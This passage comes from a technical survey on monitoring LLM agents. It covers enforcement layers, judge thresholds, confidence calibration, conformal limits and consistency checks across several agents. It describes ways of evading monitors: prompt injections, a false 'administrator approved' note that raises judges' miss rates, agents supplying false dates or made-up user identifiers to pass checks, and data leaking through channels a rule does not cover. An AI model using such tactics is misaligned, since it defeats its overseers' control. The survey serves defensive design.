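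Some safety properties are also unenforceable. "No customer waits longer than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit were 60 program steps instead, stopping the program would prevent a violation. A monitor also can't stop a moving car instantly, so the car's shield has to brake early.

### Holding actions back

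A monitor that can suppress an action and insert it later can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed such monitors, called edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). For example, an edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, which is not a safety property because a missing confirmation could always still come. The automaton holds each payment back while the agent carries on as if the payment had gone through. It releases the payment and the confirmation, in their original order, only when the agent confirms, so an unconfirmed payment is never made.

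This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. The endless runs that such a rule permits are exactly those that reach infinitely many points at which everything so far complies. The monitor releases the actions it is holding at each of these points. All safety properties qualify, and so do rules about complete transactions. The rule that every opened file must eventually be closed does not qualify if there are two or more files. An agent can keep opening one file before it closes the other, so at least one is always open and the monitor never reaches a point at which it can release anything.

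This obstacle disappears if every run ends. An edit automaton could then enforce any rule that a program can check and that is satisfied when the agent does nothing, if necessary by holding back every action until the end of the run. A coding agent that works in a private copy of a project comes close to this, because the operator can accept or discard all its changes together. But as Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot hold back an email if the agent needs the reply during the run.

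Many tool calls are like that email, or else cannot be undone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint, considers a layer that must decide on each action before it takes effect and cannot reverse it afterwards. Ideally, the layer would let no violation through and never interfere with a compliant sequence. For the confirmation rule, these aims conflict at the first payment:

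- If the layer blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed at the next step.
- If the layer allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the money is gone.

The layer cannot tell these agents apart when it has to decide. A designer can choose a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as requiring confirmation before payment. Another option is to refuse any new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. This does not ensure that the agent will confirm, but it limits the damage to one payment.

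### Rules that a program can check exactly

Ray also proves when the layer can enforce a rule without interfering with any compliant sequence, provided it can establish the facts the rule depends on without error. It can do so if and only if the rule is a safety property and the layer has enough memory to distinguish acceptable histories from unacceptable ones. The layer then enforces the rule by blocking every action that would make the history unacceptable.

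A layer that never interferes with compliant sequences can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, some infinite sequence breaks it even though, after any number of steps, the sequence so far could still continue in a compliant way. The layer has to allow each of those steps, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence.

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. By keeping a daily total for each recipient and a record of any revocation, a program can check exactly that no recipient gets more than a fixed sum per day and that the assistant sends nothing after the user has revoked its access. The two purchasing agents' shared budget is the same kind of rule, provided both orders count towards one total. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is different, because deciding whether a text contains personal data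 takes judgement.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) adds a proof that the checking program's verdicts agree with the formal meaning of its rules. The rules are written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. On τ²-bench, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the layer and none with it. When the layer explained its blocks, task success did not change significantly. The software also searched for similar, permitted alternatives to 252 blocked calls with unacceptable argument values, and found one for 88 of them. Ray shows that replacing actions does not make any further rules enforceable, though it can make a false block less harmful.

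Enforcing a rule can be easier than predicting its effects. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, and rules can test whether a counter is zero, no program can decide for every set of rules whether the rules would ever block anything. The question is decidable in a more limited language, where counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed limits. Spending caps, quotas and log-in requirements fit into this language, so designers who stay within it can have a program check for rules that never apply.

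### Misses, false blocks and base rates

For rules that need judgement, the layer can use another model, the judge, to score each action, and block those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold stops more violations but also blocks more compliant actions. Each miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and these minimums form the judge's frontier. Processing the scores differently cannot get below this frontier, so any further improvement requires a better judge or more information.

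Ray tested whether knowing the source of an instruction helps a judge identify unauthorised tool calls. The test used 123 pairs of calls with identical wording. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output, so a judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. With the source included, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. The two smaller judges benefited less. One with 3 billion parameters scored the unauthorised call higher in 15 pairs and scored the rest as ties, and one with 0.5 billion scored every pair as a tie.

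Even with an accurate judge, most blocks can be wrong if violations are rare. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, of which 100 are violations, and the layer misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 2% of compliant actions. It stops 95 violations and lets 5 through. It also stops 198 of the 9,900 compliant actions. Only 95 of its 293 blocks are therefore correct, or about 32%. In general, if *q* is the share of actions that are violations, *β* the miss rate and *α* the rate of false blocks, the share of correct blocks is

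*q*(1 − *β*) / (*q*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *q*)*α*).

| Violations per 10,000 actions | Miss rate | False-block rate | Violations let through | Compliant actions stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 2% | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 0.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 46% | 10% | 46 | 990 | 5% |

The last row uses error rates that Ray measured for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on instructions from AgentDojo.

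A low share of correct blocks can still be worth accepting. If a miss costs *λ*, a false block costs *w*, and the action is a violation with probability *p*, blocking is the better choice when

*λp* ≥ *w*(1 − *p*).

If a missed violation does 50 times as much harm as a false block, the layer should block any action with more than about a 2% chance of being a violation. Most of its blocks may then be wrong, so the operator needs an easy way to reverse the wrong ones.

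Error rates of 5% and 2% may be optimistic for a general-purpose judge. Ray had 23 judges score 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' instructions from AgentDojo. Given one of each at random, the judges ranked the attacker's instruction as riskier between 66% and 86% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better. With a threshold chosen to keep misses below 10%, one judge, Gemma 2 9B, missed about 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. With a target of 5%, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges, because there were too few attackers' instructions to set a finer threshold. The judges saw the instructions without context, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own, so a judge that sees the whole history might do considerably better.

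Attackers can also make a judge miss more violations. Ray added a short note to each attacker's instruction, claiming that an administrator had approved it. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Gemma's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. So a threshold that works for ordinary violations may fail once an attacker can write some of the text that the judge reads. The note would not affect a spending cap, because checking the cap requires no judge.

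### When blocking changes what the agent does next

These error rates come from tests in which the judge's decisions had no effect on later actions. A blocked agent may give up, correct itself or try another violation. Ray proves that tests run without the enforcement layer cannot always show which it will do.

A numerical version of his example shows why. Two systems behave identically without a layer. In both, the first action is a violation with probability 0.2 and the second is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, so a layer that tolerates no violations has to block the first action. In one system, the agent's next action after the block is still harmless. In the other, the agent tries something new, which is a violation half the time, so the layer has to block again. On average, the layer blocks 0.8 compliant actions in the first system and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 in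 the second. An operator could not tell the two systems apart using data from unblocked runs, however much they collected.

To account for these reactions, the layer has to include them in the condition for blocking:

*λp* ≥ *w*(1 − *p*) + *Γ*,

where *Γ* is the expected later cost after a block minus the expected later cost after letting the action through. If blocks tend to provoke further attempts, *Γ* may be positive, and the layer should then require a higher probability of violation before it blocks.

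A record of earlier blocks helps too. In another constructed example, an agent makes a second attempt after a block, and this attempt always gets the same score, whatever the first score was. The second attempt is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% of the time if it was low. To keep the overall risk at 5%, a layer that takes the first score into account has to stop 0.55 compliant actions on average, compared with 0.86 for a layer that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

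Ray also tested a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. There were 949 runs without an enforcement layer and 949 with each of two judges.

| | No layer | 7B judge, high threshold | 3B judge, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded without an enforcement layer, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B judge's smaller effect on attacks could be due to chance. The judges' thresholds differed, so the comparison does not show whether a smaller or a larger judge is better.

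Ray then repeated the 389 runs from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded, and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the layer and 5 only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of the attacks that succeeded only with the layer may be due to chance. Without any layer, the same 389 runs produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 the second. Repeating the runs without the layer several times would show how much the outcomes vary by chance.

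### What every guarantee presupposes

Exact and statistical guarantees both depend on conditions that the layer cannot establish by itself:

- The specification has to forbid everything its authors meant to forbid.
- The facts that the layer uses have to be true.
- The agents must have no way to act or communicate outside the layer.

A specification can be incomplete even if every rule in it is correct. Schneider discusses the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way the program can send something, some of which may be hard to find. An agent with an email tool that can also run commands on a computer may be able to send data either way. If the rule names only the email tool, the layer can enforce it perfectly and the data can still get out through a command. *LEANGUARD*'s proof would not reveal this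 gap, because it shows only that the program applies the rules as written.

False inputs can defeat a correct rule. Ray's daily spending cap needs a trusted clock to supply the date. If the agent supplied the date with each transfer, it could enter tomorrow's date and get a new allowance. Even agents that aren't malicious can supply false inputs. Dantas and colleagues report that, in the study behind the verifier tax, agents made up user identifiers and got past authentication checks with them. A rule that only requires an identifier to be present would accept these, so the enforcement layer has to look each one up in a source that the agent cannot change.

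Every relevant action has to pass through the layer, a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation. The layer also has to be isolated, meaning the agents cannot alter its rules, records or code. It should block an action whenever it cannot finish a check, as *LEANGUARD* does. Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call through if they crashed, so any input that crashed a gate would have got past it.

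With several agents, complete mediation has to cover messages as well as actions. If one agent passes a secret to another through a channel that the enforcement layer does not record, the layer has no basis for blocking the second agent from emailing the secret out.

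## How a governance agent calibrates other agents' confidence

An enforcement layer can inspect every action and message and still pass an order that is based on a mistake. For example, a purchasing agent may misread a price list and place an order that fits the budget and breaks no rule. A governance agent can catch some of these mistakes by checking how confident the agent was and how often it has been right when equally confident.

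For each answer, the governance agent receives

- the answer and the evidence given for it;
- a confidence, which the answering agent states or which software measures from its outputs;
- later on, the outcome, such as an invoice that shows the actual price.

A governance agent uses past outcomes to correct the confidence that other agents report in their new answers. It returns the corrected figure with a decision to accept the answer, request more evidence or escalate to a human. The confidence required to accept an answer depends on how serious a mistake would be.

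Whether more evidence would help depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose an agent is 70% confident that a delivery will arrive by Friday. It may not have checked whether the item is in stock, and a call to the supplier could settle the question. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Or the item may be in stock, but three in ten of the carrier's deliveries arrive late. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. No call will reduce it, so someone has to decide whether to take the risk. The agent reports 70% in both cases, so the governance agent also needs the reasons behind the figure.

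### Measuring the gap

Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence in 200 cases and is right in 150 of them. Its accuracy is 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 points. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 69% to 81%, so the true gap could be from 9 to 21 points.

Most agents state many different confidences. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use alongside other measures, sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

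ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) · |accuracy in bin *b* − mean confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* the total. If the same agent also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and is right in 60, that bin has no gap, and the ECE is (200/300) × 0.15 = 0.10.

An agent can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. For example, an agent that is right 75% of the time and always claims 75% confidence has an ECE of 0, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

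The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 200 cases, it is

(150 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.9²) / 200 = 0.21.

If the agent had claimed 75% each time, it would have received a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.1875. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point gap between its claimed confidence and its accuracy. An agent gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, so the Brier score suits training as well as measurement.

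### Correcting stated confidence

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every confidence by one number, the temperature *T*:

ln(*c′*/(1 − *c′*)) = (1/*T*) · ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

A program chooses the *T* that best fits past outcomes. To turn 90% into 75%, it has to reduce the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, which takes *T* = 2. The same temperature turns 99% into about 91% and 60% into about 55%. The agent's 60% answers needed no correction, so a program fitting all 300 answers would have to compromise.

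Temperature scaling never moves a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. Beta calibration can do this because it fits three parameters instead of one. Elahi and colleagues apply it to each model's confidences before combining them. Both methods preserve the order of the confidences, so neither improves the AUROC. An agent may be overconfident about prices but accurate about delivery dates, in which case it needs a separate correction for each kind of task.

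### Confidence from repeated samples

Software can also measure confidence by asking the agent the same question several times. If seven of ten answers put the unit price at €40, the measured confidence in €40 is 70%. With free text, the software has to recognise that "€40" and "forty euros" are the same answer. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

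*H* = −Σ *p_g* ln *p_g*,

where *p_g* is the share of answers in group *g*. If seven answers mean €40, two mean €55 and one means €48, *H* is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed.

Low entropy shows only that an agent answers consistently. If it misreads the same column of the price list every time, its entropy is 0 and its answer is still wrong. High entropy doesn't always mean that the agent lacks knowledge, because a request to name a suitable supplier may have several good answers.

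Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared the two approaches on research tasks with two models. A version of semantic entropy calculated from eight runs per task had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84. The confidence that an agent stated at the end of a single run had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.92, and did worse than semantic entropy only on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions. Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one. An operator cannot repeat a task that involves sending payments just to compare results, although the agent could still answer a single question several times before it acts.

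### Thresholds with a limit on misses

A corrected confidence is still an estimate. An operator who wants a limit on missed violations can use a conformal threshold, which requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The governance agent scores each proposed action for how likely it is to be a violation. It also needs the scores of *n* past actions that really were violations. For a tolerated miss rate *ε*, a program calculates

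*k* = ⌊*ε*(*n* + 1)⌋,

rounding down, and the enforcement layer blocks every action that scores at or above the *k*-th lowest of the past violations. With 99 past violations and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, *k* is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest violation score.

This works if the next violation, when ranked with the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It then has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest, and the layer misses it only if it is. With 18 past violations, even a threshold at the lowest score would allow a miss rate of 1/19, or about 5.3%, so with fewer than 19 examples, only blocking everything meets the 5% limit. Ray's judges blocked everything at that target because he used half of the 35 attackers' instructions, only 17 or 18 examples, to set each threshold.

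The limit holds on average over the sets of violations someone might collect. For one particular set of 99, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. The method doesn't limit false blocks. A long task needs a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any miss over ten steps within 5%, Ray's basic method splits the 5% across the steps, allowing 0.5% for each, which requires at least 199 past violations. He shows that calibrating on whole runs instead of single steps avoids this split.

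The same method can limit how many wrong answers the governance agent accepts. In that case, past wrong answers replace past violations, and the score is 1 minus the confidence.

All of this depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old violations and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. Drift breaks this assumption. Suppose one in five new violations is of a kind that was absent from the old data, and the judge misses 60% of these. The overall miss rate is then

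0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%,

and the old data give no warning of it. Drift can come from a new model version, a new supplier or an attacker who adapts. The enforcement layer can cause it too, because a blocked agent may go on to propose actions unlike those on record.

Ray proves that a stricter threshold can restore the limit against attacks, but only if the most an attack can raise the miss rate is known and is smaller than the tolerated rate. In his experiments, the false administrator's note raised most judges' miss rates by far more than 5 percentage points, which is too much for a stricter threshold to guarantee a 5% target for those judges.

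Temperatures go out of date as well. A program can refit them to recent outcomes, but a short record gives noisy estimates. With 50 outcomes and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so a 15-point drop in accuracy would probably show but a 5-point drop would not.

### Confidence during long tasks

On a long task, an agent's stated confidence may carry little information until the agent has nearly finished. Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on research questions that required web searches. The agents stated their confidence at every step.

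| Point in the run | Mean stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| End | 65% | 0.34 | 0.85 |

About 31% of the runs used for the halfway figure succeeded. Temperature scaling cannot turn 77% into 31%. Beta calibration could, but it would leave the ranking only slightly better than chance.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal largely to agents changing direction. On *BrowseComp*, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes. An agent's confidence halfway through a run often referred to a line of search that it later dropped. On command-line tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting effects, agents changed direction less often, and the AUROC of halfway confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

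Stated confidence is a poor basis for stopping research runs early. A rule that flagged every run below 90% confidence at the halfway point would have caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, barely more than the average failure rate. Applied at the end of the run, the same rule would have caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also gave better results than pausing midway to reflect, and took a similar number of steps. A governance agent can wait until the end of a web search to intervene, but not if the supervised agent makes a payment halfway through.

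Training can make early confidence more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step the probability that the whole task would succeed. The main reward for confidence was 1 − (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is the task's final result, so a lower Brier score earned a higher reward. In *ALFWorld*, a text simulation of household tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

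The ranking improved much less. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a model rewarded only for using the right format. The agent mostly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. That may be enough for a governance agent to hand over hard tasks at the start, but not to detect when an attempt has gone wrong. Hathidara trained each version only once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

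If the operator cannot retrain an agent, something outside the agent has to correct its confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) presents a method that extracts features from the whole run, such as uncertainty in the early steps and changes in confidence along the way. A simple model then converts these features into a calibrated confidence. A governance agent could use this method if it has access to the records needed to compute the features.

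### Confidence along a chain of agents

Even if every agent is well calibrated, the confidence in their combined result can be wrong. Suppose one agent reads a price, another calculates the quantity and a third books the delivery. Each is right 90% of the time, and the order is correct only if all three are right. If their errors are independent, the probability of a correct order is

0.9³ ≈ 73%.

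When three agents each handle one step of an order and are each right 90% of the time, the chance that the whole order is correct depends on how their errors overlap. It is 90% if they all fail on the same cases, perhaps because they rely on the same badly scanned document, and 70% if they never fail on the same case. If each agent claims 90% but is right only 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance falls to 42%. The governance agent therefore needs outcomes for whole orders as well as for single steps.

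When agents answer the same question, shared errors make their agreement less informative. Suppose two agents are each 80% confident and give the same answer. If they reached it independently, the combined confidence is

*c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)) = 0.64/0.68 ≈ 94%.

If one agent copied the other, it should stay at 80%.

Elahi and colleagues tested this kind of pooling on 30 pairs of open-weight models, which exchanged their reasoning once before the program combined their confidences. The combined confidences were too high, so the researchers multiplied their log-odds by a discount fitted to a separate set of answers. The median discount was 0.65, which would reduce the 94% in the example to 86%. A discount of 0.5 would give 80%, as if the second agent had added nothing, so the models in a typical pair seem to have been closer to copying each other than to answering independently.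 The discount reduced ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidences measured from the models' word probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated ones.

### When discussion raises confidence

Agents that debate can become more confident without becoming more accurate. This is easy to detect in a contest with one winner, because the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) held 60 policy debates between ten models, which privately rated their chance of winning after each speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final ratings were above 75%. The researchers also had models debate identical copies of themselves, sometimes after telling them that their chance was exactly 50%.

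In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead measured confidence in the answer. They studied debates among seven open-weight models on questions from fields such as medicine and finance. For these debates, the table below shows starting confidence calculated from the final confidence and the average rise.

| Debate | Confidence at the start | Confidence at the end |
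|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Nguyen: different models | 73% | 83% |
| Prasad and Nguyen: identical copies | 64% | 75% |
| Prasad and Nguyen: identical copies, told the odds were even | 50% | 57% |
| Pitre and colleagues: final answer right | 88% | 93% |
| Pitre and colleagues: final answer wrong | 79% | 89% |

In Pitre and colleagues' debates, groups that ended up wrong began about nine points less confident than groups that ended up right. By the end, the difference was less than four points, so the debate had removed more than half of a confidence gap that was useful for spotting wrong answers.

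These figures do not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of extra time to think. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the two by comparing debate with agents reconsidering their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Each group consisted of three copies of the same model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote on the initial answers. The gain for the third was smaller and could be due to chance. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when agents reconsidered alone. After many rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to roughly one independent opinion.

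The reasons agents write during a debate may not be independent evidence either. When a Qwen agent changed its answer after reading the others' messages, the new answer was fixed before it wrote any reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it reflected alone. A governance agent should therefore record each agent's answer and confidence before the agents read one another's messages.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made judges less confident, but their confidence still followed a belief that the experiment had induced in them. When that belief was wrong, AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.37, meaning that judges were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

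Confidence can also spread from one agent to another. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to be persuaded more by confident arguments, though it is unclear whether these arguments were also better. Some designs encourage this. The prompt in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tells debaters to pay special attention to one another's confidence scores, which helps only if the scores are informative. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) addresses this by training agents to state calibrated confidence and to use it when updating their answers. A governance agent could instead correct each score before passing it on.

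### When outcomes arrive late or never

Every correction described here depends on knowing how decisions turned out. An invoice may confirm a price within weeks, but a machine fault may take years to appear. If a task has one final result, it can be used to label all the earlier steps, as in Hathidara's training, although good steps in a failed attempt then count as failures. Errors also tend to become known before successes, because customers report wrong deliveries but rarely report correct ones. The governance agent should therefore calculate accuracy only from decisions old enough for most faults to have appeared.

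If the system blocks or escalates an action, its outcome may never be known. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers. The governance agent accepts 800, of which 720 are right, and escalates 200, of which 80 are right. The agent appears 90% accurate if only the accepted answers are counted, but its true accuracy is 80%. A human's decisions on the escalated answers can supply the missing outcomes, to the extent that the human is right.

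Some accepted answers never produce an outcome that shows whether they were right, so someone has to audit a sample of them. The sample should be random, since auditors who pick suspicious cases will make the agent look worse than it is. If they choose some cases for their risk, they should analyse those separately or weight them to correct for how likely they were to be chosen.

### Who calibrates the governance agent

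A governance agent's corrected confidence can also be wrong, so it needs its own record of ECE and Brier scores. Adding more agents built on the same model is a poor substitute. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested three GPT-5.5 Chat agents on judging whether evidence supported a claim, using 1,950 examples from six test sets. Their confidence had an AUROC of 0.535 before they read one another's arguments and 0.606 afterwards. Judgements with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, while those with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time. A correction that preserves the order of the confidences cannot fix this, because the more confident judgements were less accurate.

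Grossi and colleagues describe a regress in which every enforcer needs another enforcer. It can end at outcomes that no agent produces, such as invoices, returned goods and human checks of randomly chosen cases. A fixed program can compute ECE, fit a temperature and set a conformal threshold without a language model, and it should keep its records where the agents cannot change them.

Deciding whether an answer was right may still take judgement. If a language model does this, its errors affect every figure calculated from its judgements. Suppose it marks one in five wrong answers as right and makes no other mistakes. The agent that was right in 150 of 200 cases then appears to be right in 160, and overconfident by 10 percentage points instead of 15.

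## How a governance agent checks agents' outputs for consistency

A governance agent can check another agent's outputs for consistency immediately, by comparing them with one another or with a record. By contrast, correcting that agent's confidence requires past outcomes, which may take years to arrive. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general principle that when questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related in a corresponding way. If an agent's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong, but the check does not show which.

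When a governance agent oversees several agents, it checks whether their statements contradict one another, whether their probabilities are consistent, whether their claims match a database or simulator, and whether they can carry out all their plans.

### Contradictory statements

To find contradictions, the governance agent

1. splits each output into separate claims, noting the subject, value, unit, date and source of each;
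2. groups the claims that concern the same subject;
3. tests whether all the claims in a group can be true;
4. returns any conflicting claims to the agents with their sources.

Careless grouping of outputs causes false alarms. If one agent reports a price of €40 and another reports €48.40, both may be right, because the higher price may include 21% tax.

Comparing claims two at a time misses some contradictions. For example, one agent may report that a supplier always delivers within three days, another that it ordered a pump from this supplier on Monday, and another that the pump will arrive on Friday. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. A solver can find such conflicts once the claims are translated into logical form. A language model can do the translation, with the same risk of error as when it translates written rules.

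### Probabilities that do not fit together

Suppose two agents assess the same insurance portfolio for the same year. One puts the chance of a loss above 50 million at 10%, and the other puts the chance of a loss above 100 million at 14%. Every loss above 100 million is also above 50 million, so these figures cannot both hold. The true chances could be

- 20% and 14%, so that only the 10% figure is wrong;
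- 10% and 4%, so that only the 14% figure is wrong;
- 12% and 6%, so that both are wrong.

A program can measure the conflict by treating the probabilities as prices for bets. A gambler buys a ticket for €10 that pays €100 if the loss exceeds 50 million, and sells a ticket for €14 that pays the buyer €100 if the loss exceeds 100 million. He gains €4 if both tickets pay out or neither does, and €104 if the loss falls between the two amounts. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it fits some probability distribution, exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a profit. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate language models without waiting for outcomes.

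Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest guaranteed profit,

max over *b* of min over *j* of Σ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the stated probability of event *i*, *bᵢ* is the stake on it, and *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if the event occurs in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The stakes, ignoring their signs, may add up to at most 1. For the insurance figures, the answer is 0.02. This is also the smallest change, 2 percentage points to each figure, that makes them coherent, at 12% each.

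This calculation finds conflicts that comparing the figures two at a time would miss. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the adjacent range, and 81.67% for the two ranges together. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two.

Some tolerance is necessary because a model may answer 48% one time and 50% the next. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses a logarithmic measure that penalises errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. If a model gives 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite, the violation scores about 0.010, which is the paper's threshold. Giving 89% and 1% also misses the required total of 100% by ten points, but scores about 0.057. This weighting seems right for rare losses, where confusing 1% with 11% would be a serious mistake.

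### Claims that a program can recompute

When a claim comes from a calculation or a record, the governance agent can repeat the calculation or query and compare the results. Dong's reinsurance agents, for example, work with simulators of catastrophes and capital. Suppose a simulator generates 10,000 possible years, and losses exceed 50 million in 1,000 of them and 100 million in 400. The estimated probabilities are then 10% and 4%, with margins of error of about 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points. These results support the agent that said 10% and contradict the one that said 14%.

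The two recomputed figures cannot conflict, because every year with a loss above 100 million also has a loss above 50 million. But if the simulator underestimates storms, both figures will be too low.

After an agent acts on a database, the governance agent compares the agent's report of what it did with the database record. This can reveal failures that produce no error message, such as most of the failures in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests. The governance agent has to run the query itself, because if it relies on a result that the agent copied into a message, it is only comparing the agent's claims with one another.

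### Plans that cannot all be carried out

For plans, the governance agent lists when each step happens, what it uses, what it requires and what it changes. It then looks for three kinds of conflict:

- **Shared resources.** Three agents each plan an order for €4,000 from a budget of €10,000. Any two orders fit, but all three do not.
- **Broken conditions.** One agent books repairs to the loading bay for Friday, and another schedules a delivery there on the same day.
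- **Circular waiting.** One agent will pay a deposit once the contract is signed, and another will sign once the deposit is paid.

If the steps have no fixed times, there may be too many possible orders to check. Two plans of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Comparing the steps in pairs takes only 100 comparisons, but it misses conflicts that involve three or more steps. The governance agent can instead fix one order and simulate the merged plan, provided the enforcement layer makes the agents follow that order.

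### When no human can verify the answer

Consistency checks can find mistakes even in a system that is better at its task than any human. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change the value of the position. In 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a system that rarely fails on random cases may still have many failures that random sampling misses.

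In 78 of 1,560 cases in a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Anyone can see that something is wrong in these cases without knowing the right decision.

An agent that passes one consistency check may still fail another. When Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, the share of serious conflicts between its two forecasts fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But serious conflicts between its forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise may be partly due to chance, since the paraphrase test had only 104 questions.

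### What violations predict about accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten rules of probability, then correlated the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores. The table shows the correlations for some of the rules. A positive value means forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
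|---|---|---|
| *P*(A) · *P*(B given A) = *P*(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
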